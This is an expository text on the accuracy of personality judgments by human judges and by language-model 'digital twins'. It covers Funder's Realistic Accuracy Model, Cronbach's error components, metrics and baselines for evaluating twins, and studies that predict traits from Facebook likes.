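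*Accuracy of Personality Trait Judgments Based on Environmental and Social Media Cues* (2019) describes a 2002 study in which Gosling and colleagues had strangers judge people's personalities from their offices or bedrooms alone. In each setting, fewer than 20 of the cues the researchers measured were valid, but the judges used more than 50. To judge conscientiousness from an office, they correctly relied on whether it was clean, neat and organized, but also on whether it was large, comfortable and expensive, none of which were valid cues. The only valid cue to agreeableness was having an office in a busy part of the building. No judge used it, and their ratings of agreeableness were not accurate.

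The method can only assess cues that the researchers thought to list. Judges rated extraversion from bedrooms fairly accurately without using either of the valid cues on the list, so they must have used something the researchers hadn't recorded. The same problem would affect anyone trying to identify which parts of a prompt a language model relied on.

### The judge, the target, the trait and the information

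Accuracy varies with who is judging, whom they are judging, which trait they are judging and what information they have. Psychologists call these moderators. In Funder's account, each moderator matters because it affects one or more of the stages.

Good judges of personality notice cues and use them well. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*, for example, reports that people who were better at recognising emotions were also better at ranking the people they judged on each trait. Good targets, meaning people who are easy to judge accurately, act in line with their personalities in many settings, so they give more relevant cues and more people can see them. Acquaintances from different parts of their lives describe them in much the same way.

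Accuracy seems to vary far more between targets (the people being judged) than between judges. In a study of 380 participants presented by W. W. Norton, Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz (2013) estimated a slope for every judge and every target. A slope is roughly how much the ratings rise when the target really is higher on some quality, so a steeper slope means greater accuracy. The standard deviation of the slopes was 0.04 for judges and 0.20 for targets. If the average slope were 0.30, about two-thirds of judges would fall between 0.26 and 0.34, and about two-thirds of targets between 0.10 and 0.50.

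The judge's skill still matters. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) examined four large samples and found that better judges were more accurate when the target was a good one. The Realistic Accuracy Model predicts this, because even a perceptive judge has little to work with when the target reveals nothing. *Searching for the Open Book* found that some targets were more readable than others, but that readability on one common measure of accuracy was not associated with readability on the other two.

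Targets may differ as much in how easy they are for programs to judge as they do for human judges, though this is an inference that Human and Biesanz did not test. If so, a trial on one person is weak evidence of how well a program works. Wellyanto and colleagues built their replica from one team member's messages, and Guo and colleagues used one volunteer's. Good results could mean that the method is good or that the person is easy to predict. A tester needs many targets and should report how much the scores vary between them as well as the average.

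A "good trait" is one that is easy to judge accurately because people show it often and visibly. Judges agree much more about whether someone is talkative than about whether they brood, and they find other people's behaviour easier to rate than their beliefs and values. This visibility is much the same as observability in Vazire's model.

More information helps a judge, but a little of the right kind can be more useful than a lot of the wrong kind. Ten minutes of watching Teresa at a party would reveal more about her sociability than an hour of watching her on a bus, where nearly everybody just sits. Psychologists call the bus a strong situation, because its norms leave little room for differences between people, and the party a weak one. Stress can also bring out cues to personality. In an experiment that Funder describes, judges rated neuroticism more accurately after watching people give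 a short speech on camera than after watching them in a more relaxed situation.

Extra information can make some judgments less accurate. One study in *Accuracy of Personality Trait Judgments Based on Environmental and Social Media Cues* compared email, telephone and face-to-face conversations. Judgments of extraversion became more accurate, and judgments of conscientiousness less accurate, from email to telephone to face-to-face. The chapter's explanation is that faces and voices distract judges from the relevant cues in what a person writes.

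### Why judges agree before they are right

Blackman and Funder (1998), in *The Effect of Information on Consensus and Accuracy in Personality Judgment*, varied how much judges saw of the person they were judging. Each of 360 judges watched videotapes of one of six people in conversation, for 5 to 10, 15 to 20 or 25 to 30 minutes, and then described that person's personality. The researchers measured accuracy by how well the judges' descriptions agreed with the people's self-descriptions, and consensus by how well the judges agreed with one another.

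| | Shortest viewing | Longest viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the target (accuracy) | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Agreement among judges (consensus) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Only the rise in accuracy, not the rise in consensus, was statistically significant. Funder's explanation is that strangers already agree because they share stereotypes. Suppose five strangers meet Teresa, a woman in her fifties who works in payroll. All five describe her as "orderly, cautious, a bit dull" because they grew up with the same ideas about payroll clerks, and they would agree just as much if she were reckless. Half an hour later, after hearing her tell a filthy joke about the superintendent, they replace "dull" with "funny". They agree about as much as before, but now because of something Teresa did.

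One result in the study supports this explanation. With longer viewing, consensus became more closely associated with accuracy, although the amount of consensus stayed the same. The psychologist David Kenny's mathematical model includes a similar change. Consensus starts at 0.20 between people who have just met the target, when it comes entirely from stereotypes, and levels off at 0.40, when it comes entirely from the target's personality. Blackman and Funder may not have found this rise because most of it, in Kenny's model, takes place within the target's first few acts, before even the shortest tape was over.

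The gain in accuracy was small, and it was strong only for the most visible traits, such as those related to extraversion. A separate group of acquaintances, who had known the targets for 14 months on average, did much better than the judges did after half an hour. The study also had 360 judges but only six targets, and targets differed so much that another six might have produced a steeper rise or none.

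Agreement between models is probably weak evidence for the same reason. If three language models all describe Teresa, a payroll clerk, as cautious about money, they may have found this in her data, or they may all have learned the same stereotype of payroll clerks from similar text. Agreement between three answers from one model is even weaker evidence. A tester could check by changing Teresa's job in the prompt to "stunt driver" and nothing else. If the models now agree that she is a spendthrift, they were relying on the job.

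### Teresa's data, with a model as the judge

Researchers have applied Funder's stages beyond face-to-face meetings. *Accuracy of Personality Trait Judgments Based on Environmental and Social Media Cues* applies them to people who judge others from rooms, emails and online profiles, and *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) brings them into research on computer-based assessment. Applying the stages one by one to Teresa's data is a further inference, and experiments support only some of its steps. Suppose the question is still how anxious she is, and the judge is a language model or a fitted statistical model.

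Teresa has used a chatbot for two years, mostly for spreadsheet formulas and recipes. The main problem with her chat log is relevance, because calm people and anxious people ask for spreadsheet formulas in much the same way. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot running on GPT-4 talked with people and then estimated their Big Five traits. When it was told to draw out information about personality, its estimates correlated 0.44 on average with the traits. The average was 0.22 with more emphasis on natural conversation. It was 0.12 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant, and the correlation for one trait was about zero. GPT-4 was the judge throughout, so the most likely explanation for the drop is that people revealed less about their personalities.

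The log does contain one good cue. Teresa asked at three o'clock one morning whether two of Dan's tablets were safe together. The cue is available, but it is one message among thousands, so detection may fail. If the builders use retrieval to find messages that resemble the question "Is Teresa anxious?", a message about tablets may never reach the model. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) offers indirect evidence that cues are sparse in chat logs. In records from 212 people in India, a program needed on average 12 per cent of a person's ChatGPT log to infer their gender, but only 7 per cent of their YouTube searches. ChatGPT logs were still the best source for age, education and voting preference. Cues to anxiety may be distributed differently from cues to these demographic facts.

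Utilization could fail too, if the model decided that the tablets were Teresa's own and that she was ill.

**A set of likes.** Gosling and colleagues distinguish identity claims, which people make to remind themselves or tell others who they are, from behavioural residue, the traces people leave without meaning to. A framed certificate is an identity claim, and a sink full of dirty dishes is residue. Likes can be either. Teresa liked a brain-injury charity, which shows her friends what she supports, but she has never liked a page about lying awake. It is again doubtful that her likes are relevant to anxiety, and anything she wouldn't want her friends to see is unavailable.

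Detection is hardly a problem, since a fitted model takes every column of the table as input. Utilization is a bigger problem, because the weight on a like reflects what that like tends to mean among the people in the data used to fit the model. If most people who like the charity do so because a colleague ran a marathon for it, the model will weight Teresa's like as if she had the same reason.

**In a two-hour interview**, the interviewer can ask about worry directly, so relevance should be much better. The GPT-4 experiment supports this, and so does an older study that Funder describes. In that study, some listeners heard people interviewed about their thoughts and feelings, and others heard interviews about daily activities. The first group's impressions were closer to how the speakers and their close friends saw them. Availability depends on what Teresa is willing to say. She may mention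 Dan's accident and leave out the nights. A transcript also omits her tone of voice, so a reader would miss the catch in it when she says that Dan is doing fine.

A model can receive the whole transcript in its prompt but may still make poor use of it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three language models on 555 semi-structured interviews. Neither longer stretches of text nor step-by-step reasoning made their trait estimates more accurate. This suggests a failure at detection or utilization, but the extra text may have contained few relevant cues, and the criterion was a ten-item questionnaire, which measures each trait only roughly, with two questions.

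A tester can look for the stage that failed. Dan could go through the data and mark every passage that he thinks shows how anxious his sister is. If he finds none, the problem is relevance or availability, and a better model won't help much. If he finds some, the tester can give the model only those passages and ask the question again. A correct answer suggests that the model had overlooked them before, which is a failure of detection. If the answer is still wrong, the model probably misunderstood the passages, though the mistake could be Dan's. This procedure follows from the Realistic Accuracy Model but is not an established test.

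### Objections to the model

The Realistic Accuracy Model assumes that Teresa really has some level of anxiety for a judge to get right. Constructivists deny this, and so, in a different way, did psychologists known as situationists. They argued that people's behaviour varies so much between situations that traits are of little use for predicting it, with a correlation of about 0.40 at most. According to the summary in W. W. Norton, defenders of traits answer that 0.40 is more impressive than it looks and that many important effects of situations are no larger. On a question with two equally common answers, such as whether someone is above or below the median, a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to being right about 70 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Differences between people can also persist when their behaviour changes. For example, Teresa talks more at a party than at a funeral,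 but she talks less than Luis at both.

The stages also don't require broad traits. They can work for any fact about a person that leaves evidence. Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, still assume there is a truth about the target but criticise the field for relying too heavily on broad traits and self-reports. Users of their phone app watch a short video of a stranger and then predict the stranger's answers to five specific questions. Some are trivia questions, for which the user predicts whether the stranger knew the answer, so the criterion is the stranger's actual performance. This reply is less helpful where there may be no fact yet. If Teresa has never considered what she would do if Dan asked to move out, a judge may have nothing to be accurate about until she decides.

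Another complaint is that the Realistic Accuracy Model lists conditions for accuracy without predicting how much accuracy they will produce. It gives no reason to expect 0.27 rather than 0.50 from half an hour of video, whereas Kenny's model does give figures. It could also be used to explain any bad judgment after the event, since someone can always find a stage to blame. This is a fair criticism, and the 0.41 calculated earlier shows how the stages combine without predicting anyone's score. But the model does predict the direction of effects, and some of those predictions could have failed. It implied that good judges would show their advantage with good targets, which the four samples confirmed. Connelly and Ones also used it to form hypotheses about which traits and kinds of acquaintance would produce more accurate ratings, then tested them.

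The most important objection for digital twins is that Funder was describing human judges. People get distracted, forget, and can take in only so much, so it makes sense to separate noticing a cue from interpreting it. A fitted model does both in a single calculation and may use combinations of thousands of likes that no person would recognise as cues. For programs, then, "detection" and "utilization" are at best rough labels for where an error arose.

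Relevance and availability are different, because they depend on the target and the records, whether the judge is a person or a machine. A program can't learn about Teresa's sleepless nights from data that contain no trace of them. But it can affect how much she reveals, just as a person can. Funder gives the example of a boss who gets angry at bad news, so employees hide their mistakes and the boss ends up knowing the least about how they are doing. If Teresa believes that the school district can read her chats, she probably won't mention Dan in them.

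## Which number shows that a model knows this person and not people in general?

Almost everyone says that they keep their promises, so a program given no information about Teresa can correctly predict that she will say so too. Psychologists ran into the same problem with human judges. In the early 1950s, they would ask a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, add up the judge's errors, and treat a low total as a sign of empathy. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a University of Illinois technical report, Cronbach (1954) showed that this total mixes four kinds of error, and that a judge can keep it low by knowing only what the average person is like. His similar critique in 1955 was a major reason psychologists avoided the subject for a long time afterward.

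### Four kinds of error

Glenn and Denise each predict how three colleagues will rate themselves on three statements, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The statements are "I keep my promises", "I like trying new food" and "I often worry".

| | Promises | New food | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa's own answers | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Luis's own answers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Carol's own answers | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average answer | 6 | 3 | 3 |
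| Glenn's prediction for each of them | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Denise's prediction for Teresa | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Denise's prediction for Luis | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Denise's prediction for Carol | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Glenn gives the same three numbers for everybody. Denise puts her colleagues in the right order and the right distance apart on every statement, but she overestimates how keen people in general are on new food and how worried they are. The squares of the nine errors add up to 10 for Glenn and 15 for Denise.

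Cronbach split each prediction error into four parts. Elevation is the gap between the judge's average prediction and the average answer. Denise's predictions average 5 and the real answers average 4, so elevation adds 1 point to each of her predictions. Differential elevation is error about who gives higher answers overall. Luis's answers average 5, a point above the group, but Glenn's predictions for him are no higher than for anyone else. Stereotype accuracy is how well the judge predicts which statements get higher answers from people in general. The real answers on worry average a point below the overall average, but Denise's predictions for worry are level with her overall average. Differential accuracy is how well the judge predicts what remains of one person's answer to one statement after allowing for that person's average and that statement's average.

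In symbols, with y for predictions, x for answers, p for a person, i for a statement and a bar for an average:

yₚᵢ − xₚᵢ = (ȳ − x̄) + [(ȳₚ − ȳ) − (x̄ₚ − x̄)] + [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)] + (y′ₚᵢ − x′ₚᵢ)

The primed values are y and x with the averages removed. Glenn's error for Luis and new food is 3 − 5 = −2, which is the sum of four parts: 0, −1, 0 and −1. Squaring each part and adding it up over all nine predictions gives the following totals. They all measure error, even those with "accuracy" in the name, so lower is better.

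| Component | Glenn | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 9 |
| Differential elevation | 6 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 6 |
| Differential accuracy | 4 | 0 |
| Total squared error | 10 | 15 |

Glenn wins, even though he would have made the same predictions for any three strangers. If every statement measured morale, differential elevation would show whether a judge could tell whose morale was high. On a mixed questionnaire like this one, it may reflect little more than response style.

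Judges can improve their stereotype accuracy without learning about any individual. Cronbach describes an experiment by Lorge and Diamond in which people estimated how many test-takers would pass each item of an ability test. The worst judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the real pass rates. After the researchers told them the true figures for a few items, the correlation rose to 0.73, which is where the best judges had started. A language model has presumably learned many such figures from its training text.

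### Normative and distinctive accuracy

Researchers now usually divide agreement into two parts. Normative accuracy comes from knowing what people in general are like, and distinctive accuracy from knowing how the target differs from them. Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model estimates both with a single regression. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a study of whether people judge attractive targets more accurately, sets it out in essentially this form:

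judge's rating = b₀ + b₁ × N + b₂ × D + error

N is the average self-rating on an item across the whole sample, and D is the target's own self-rating minus N. The weight b₁ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the average person, and b₂ measures how closely they follow the target's departures from the average. If we fit the equation to all nine of Glenn's predictions at once, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0. For Denise, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is 1. A real study uses many more items and estimates separate weights for each pair of judge and target.

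A high b₁ can also come from thinking well of people. Most people describe themselves favourably, so the average profile is flattering. *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating, treats the normative part of agreement as partly a measure of positive evaluation. A model that describes everyone as kind and reliable would therefore get some credit for normative accuracy.

Normative accuracy is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether Teresa will say she keeps her promises, but it isn't evidence that her interview contributed anything.

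### The scores in common use

Studies of digital twins rarely report Cronbach's components or Biesanz's weights. The simplest score they do report is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the same option as the person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on 1,052 simulated Americans, used this score for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Exact-match accuracy suits questions whose options have no order, such as religion. It is harsh for answers on a scale, because a prediction of 5 counts as just as wrong as a prediction of 1 if the person said 6.

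For answers on a scale, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used the closeness measure on which the party-goers' models scored 0.87. It equals 1 − MAD/range, where MAD (mean absolute deviation) is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's.

Correlations can be calculated by question or by person from the same table of answers. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers across all the people. Researchers can also take one person at a time and correlate the twin's answers with that person's answers across all the questions. To average many correlations, researchers often apply Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1, and then convert the average back. The averages below are simple means of the untransformed correlations.

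| Score | Glenn | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| 1 − MAD/range | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Correlation across questions, averaged over people | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Correlation across people, for each question | 0 | 1.00 |

Only the last row separates them clearly. Glenn's correlation is undefined because one column doesn't vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

Glenn reaches a correlation of 0.91 across questions because people tend to agree with some statements more than others. Teresa, Luis, Carol and Glenn all give their highest answer to the statement about promises. Anyone who knows that people claim to keep their promises more than they claim to worry will get a high correlation for nearly every target. A high correlation is easier to get when the statements differ more in popularity.

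Comparing studies therefore requires knowing whether each one correlated across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues correlated across questions for each participant, so Park's much higher figures are not comparable with the mega-study's. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. On 17 tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline. The correlations across questions were medium to large. In a personality test, the correlations across questions stayed higher than those across people even when the prompt contained only demographics or nothing about the person.

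Subtracting each question's average first removes most of this advantage. Teresa's own answers become 0, −1 and +1. Subtracting Denise's average prediction for each statement from her predictions for Teresa gives the same three numbers. Glenn is left with three zeros.

Rankings need the same care, because a twin that gave everybody the most popular order could also score well. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* had participants put three social-media claims in order, and scored their twins with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If Teresa's order is A, B, C and her twin's is B, A, C, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is 1/3.

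### Equal errors, different order

Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate how much they feel a lack of control on a scale of 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full data might predict 3 and 5. Both models miss each answer by 1 point, so both have an accuracy (1 − MAD/range) of 0.83, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. Similarly, on the real answers to that question, fuller data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

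The second model's mistake is also much easier to fix. A researcher who collects a few real answers can see that its predictions are a point too high and subtract one. No such correction will turn 3 and 3 into 2 and 4. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in surveys generally, human answers can correct a twin's average error but can't supply information about individuals that its predictions lack.

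There can be little of that information even when a correlation is clearly above zero. At r = 0.2, roughly the average in the mega-study, the best straight-line correction of the twins' answers reduces squared error by 0.2², or 4 per cent, compared with predicting the average for everybody.

Besides missing a constant error, a correlation across people doesn't apply to questions with unordered options, which made up 89 of the 183 test questions in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study. It also depends on who is in the sample, because it is easier to rank people by their interest in nightclubs when they differ widely in age and occupation than when they are all payroll clerks of the same age.

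### What a know-nothing model would score

An accuracy score means little without a baseline, the score a model can reach without individual knowledge of the target. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, a model that always answered 4 would score 0.71, slightly better than a model with an accuracy of 0.70.

The weakest baseline is random guessing, which still scored 0.63 in the mega-study. A stronger one is the empty persona, in which the same language model answers the same questions without any personal data. When Kinzinger and Hartmann removed the data from one of their twins, its accuracy was still 0.65 to 0.66, but the correlation across people was 0. Peng and colleagues also tested a demographics-only persona, which received 14 facts such as age, income and political party.

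These two baselines depend on what the language model has learned about people. A tester can also fit a simple statistical predictor to other people's real answers, which can be harder to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a lookup table that predicted answers from a respondent's demographics. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and none of the language models did better. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting categories, reached 62.2 per cent. On a survey of values in many countries, the language models scored 14 to 22 points below the table when they gave a single answer.

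In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had language models read a person's social-media posts and then fill in a Big Five questionnaire as that person. They used one baseline of each kind: answers drawn at random from the known distribution of scores in the population, and each model's answers without any posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions.

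Correlations need baselines as well. If older people worry less, a model given only each person's age would have a correlation above zero across people, even though it had no information about Teresa except her age. To check whether a twin captures more than demographics, a tester can predict everyone's answers from demographics, subtract those predictions from both the people's answers and the twins' answers, and correlate what is left.

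### Dividing by test-retest consistency

Park and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by the person's own test-retest consistency and call the result normalized accuracy. Their twins matched 68.85 per cent of survey answers, and participants matched 81.25 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the normalized accuracy was 0.85. Allowing for people's inconsistency is sensible, but 0.85 does not mean 85 per cent of the best possible score.

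Suppose Teresa says yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers agree if both are yes (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are no (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so her test-retest consistency is 82 per cent. A model that always guesses yes is right 90 per cent of the time. Its normalized accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or 1.10.

A model that imitated her perfectly, saying yes nine times in ten at random, would match her only 82 per cent of the time and score 1.00, which is lower than a model that always says yes. When repeated answers are independent, the probability of a person's most likely answer is always at least as high as the probability that two of their answers agree. On yes-or-no questions, always giving the most likely answer can score up to 1.21, when that answer's probability is about 0.71.

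The ratio can also overstate how well a model captures an inconsistent person. Someone who picks at random among four options repeats 25 per cent of their answers, and any model will match 25 per cent of them. The normalized accuracy is then 1.00, even though the answers have no pattern for a model to capture.

Park and colleagues define a score of 1.0 as predicting a person's answers as accurately as the person replicates them. This is a meaningful benchmark, particularly for imitation, but a score of 0.85 doesn't show how well the model would have done with only a demographic description. In that study, the demographic score was 0.71. Peng and colleagues make the same criticism of the first test of the Twin-2K-500 twins, which reported a ratio of 88 per cent without a demographics-only comparison. Wang and colleagues add that such ratios don't establish how many human answers a researcher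 could do without.

People's repeated answers aren't independent, which makes the divisor harder to interpret. People who remember what they ticked two weeks ago may tick it again, which raises their consistency, while a real change of mind lowers it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which draws on a survey that most respondents answered again after ten days, treats human consistency as a lower bound for this reason. Timing may also favour the twins slightly. Park and colleagues' participants gave their interviews before the first round of questions, and the researchers scored the twins against that round, so changes of opinion over the next two weeks did not affect the twins' scores.

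A model's correlation with people's scores should be divided by the square root of the correlation between their scores on two occasions. Suppose each of two questionnaire scores is a person's true level plus independent random error. If each score correlates 0.8 with the true level, they correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. A perfect model of the true level would correlate 0.8 with either score, so dividing by the square root of 0.64 gives it a score of 1. Dividing by 0.64 would give it 1.25. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root for this reason, and adjusts it further for the model's own inconsistency. The choice hardly matters when answers are very consistent. Participants' Big Five scores correlated 0.95 with their scores two weeks later, and the square root of 0.95 is 0.97.

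Noisy answers can greatly lower the highest correlation a model can reach. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. Even a perfect model could not correlate more than 0.37 with such ratings. Averaging several ratings per image raised that maximum to 0.74, and the model in the study reached 0.26.

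### The share of the gap closed

A better summary puts the model between a floor and a ceiling. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposed one for economic theories and called it completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Suppose 60 per cent of residents lean towards yes in a vote on the school tax, 40 per cent lean towards no, and each answers in line with their leaning nine times in ten. Always guessing yes is right 58 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), while a model that knew everyone's leaning would be right 90 per cent of the time. A set of twins that is right 74 per cent of the time has a normalized accuracy of 74/82, or 0.90. It reduces the error rate from 42 per cent to 26 per cent, when the lowest possible rate is 10 per cent, so it closes 16/32, or half, of the gap. Always guessing yes has a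 normalized accuracy of 0.71 but closes none of the gap.

The ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach, is hard to determine. Test-retest consistency of 82 per cent could come from residents who each give their usual answer nine times in ten, which puts the ceiling at 90 per cent. It could also come from a town where 64 per cent of residents always give the same answer and the other 36 per cent answer at random, which puts the ceiling at 82 per cent. For yes-or-no questions with independent answers, the ceiling could be anywhere between those two figures, so a tester should report that the twins have closed somewhere between 0.50 and 0.67 of the gap.

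The same calculation on Park and colleagues' survey figures, with a floor of 0.71 and a ceiling of 1.0, gives 0.14/0.29, or about 0.48. If repeated answers are independent, the true ceiling is at least as high as the participants' consistency, so 0.48 is the most the interviews can have achieved on this measure.

The ceiling is the best accuracy available from a particular set of facts about people. Economists often estimate it by training a flexible machine-learning algorithm on the same data, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes. Adding a two-hour interview to those facts may raise the ceiling, so completeness figures from studies with different inputs aren't comparable.

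Researchers who compare models with brains and perception study the same problem under the name "noise ceiling". *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) recommends estimating an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) finds that common estimates are too low, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are. These methods don't transfer directly to models of one person. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which tests models of how people in general recognise images, correlates each participant's responses with the average of everybody else's and uses the result as a lower bound on the ceiling. A model of Teresa has to predict her responses better than that average does to show that it captures her in particular.

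### Too little spread

Twins' answers usually vary less from person to person than people's own answers do, as they did on 154 of the mega-study's 164 outcomes. The usual check is to divide the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of the people's answers. Peng and colleagues treat a ratio approaching 1 as a sign that the twins are no longer too similar to one another.

Cronbach gives a reason to be careful with that advice. A judge's squared errors are smallest when the standard deviation of the predictions equals the real standard deviation multiplied by the correlation between the predictions and the truth. Suppose a teacher estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16, and the estimates correlate 0.4 with the real scores. If the teacher spreads the estimates as widely as the real scores, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 17.5 points, which is worse than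 the 16 points that a teacher who knew nothing about the pupils would get by calling them all average. The best standard deviation for the estimates is 0.4 × 16, or 6.4 points, which reduces the error to 14.7.

When the evidence about a person is weak, it may be reasonable for a twin's answers to stay close to the average. This is still a serious fault in a simulated population, where people with strong opinions would seem to disappear, so the right spread depends on the purpose. A spread ratio is hard to interpret without the correlation, because anyone can raise the ratio to 1 by adding random noise. Zhang and Ma note that builders can make a language model's output more varied, but that nobody has tested whether the extra variety reflects real differences between people.

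Predictions near the middle also do well for most people, because most people score near the middle. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore reported errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high trait scores. Models often did worse for low and high scorers, or did well for one of these groups and badly for the other. Teresa scored 2.1 out of 5 on extraversion, so an average error would tend to hide how well a model predicts people like her.

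### When Teresa is the only target

Many people who want a model of one person will test it only on that person. They then can't compute a correlation across people, and the correlation across questions has the same weakness that produced Glenn's 0.91.

Denise predicted that Teresa would give "I often worry" a 6. Teresa gave it a 4, and the average answer is 3. The rest of the table shows that Denise overestimates everyone's worry by 2 points. Without those other rows, her prediction would look like a real but exaggerated insight into Teresa. A tester who has only Teresa's row can't tell whether a model has learned something about her or predicts high worry for everybody.

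The tester therefore needs data from other people even to evaluate a model of one person. Their answers to the same questions give the averages to subtract. Running the model without its personal data shows what it would predict for anybody. Replacing Teresa's interview with Carol's is a harder test, because the prompt keeps the same length and style. If the resulting predictions match Teresa's answers just as well, the model has not used what is particular to Teresa.

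The measurement also requires many questions. With 20 unrelated questions, a model with no information about the individual will produce a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in 20, even after the tester has subtracted the averages. Answers to questions about the same subject tend to be correlated, so 20 questions about money provide less evidence than 20 unrelated questions.

Even a long questionnaire may not help if Teresa's answers are typical. Subtracting the averages would then leave almost nothing to predict, and a model of her would score the same as a model of everyone. The tester would have to ask questions that she would answer unusually, such as what she would give up for Dan.

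## What do digital footprints reveal about a person?

People who build footprint models need records and questionnaire scores from thousands of people, so they already have the comparison data that someone testing a single twin lacks. The best-known studies tried to predict users' Big Five personality traits from their Facebook records, such as which bands, shops or jokes they had "liked".

### From likes to a trait score

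*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave them psychological tests and asked for access to their profiles. The researchers made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things that volunteers had liked. A cell contained 1 if the volunteer had liked that thing and 0 otherwise. The average volunteer had 170 likes, so nearly every cell contained 0.

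A regression with a weight for every column would have had almost as many weights as people, and it would have fitted many coincidences. Kosinski and colleagues therefore first compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, which finds likes that tend to occur together and combines them into components. If people who like one crossword page often like other crossword pages, a dictionary and a radio quiz, a single component can capture most of the information in those columns, and anyone who likes several of them scores high on it. Real components are weighted sums of every column, and few have such a clear meaning. The researchers kept 100 components, which turned each person's row into 100 numbers.

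They then fitted a linear regression:

predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The Cs are a person's component scores, α is the starting value and the βs are the weights. To test whether the weights worked for new people, the researchers divided the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights to nine of them and predicted the scores of the tenth. They did this ten times, holding out a different group each time, so they always predicted a person's score using weights fitted only to other people.

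The predictions correlated 0.43 with openness and 0.40 with extraversion. For the other three traits and for satisfaction with life, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.30. Age was much easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.75.

For characteristics with two categories, the paper reports percentages that are easy to mistake for the share of people the model labels correctly. The model "correctly discriminates" between Democrats and Republicans in 85 per cent of cases, for example. This means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model gives the Democrat the higher probability of being a Democrat 85 per cent of the time. For sexual orientation among men, the figure was 88 per cent. Only 4.3 per cent of the men counted as gay, so labelling every man straight would be correct for about 96 per cent of them but would score 50 per cent on the paper's measure.

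Many of the useful likes had no obvious connection with what they predicted. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on popular pages that each provided a little information.

Kosinski and colleagues also say that, for openness, a person's likes are roughly as informative as their test score. They base this on the questionnaire's test-retest correlation of 0.50, which is not far above the 0.43 correlation between likes and test scores. The claim still holds after correcting for random error, since the likes would correlate 0.43 ÷ √0.50, or 0.61, with a person's true level of openness, and a single test score would correlate √0.50, or 0.71. But 0.50 is low for a personality questionnaire. According to Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev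 (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, retests a few weeks apart usually correlate between about 0.67 and 0.85, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. With a retest correlation of 0.80, a single test score would have correlated 0.89 with the true level, and the likes would have looked much less like a substitute.

### The contest with friends

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data from the same app on 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from the volunteers' likes correlated 0.56 with their questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by their Facebook friends.

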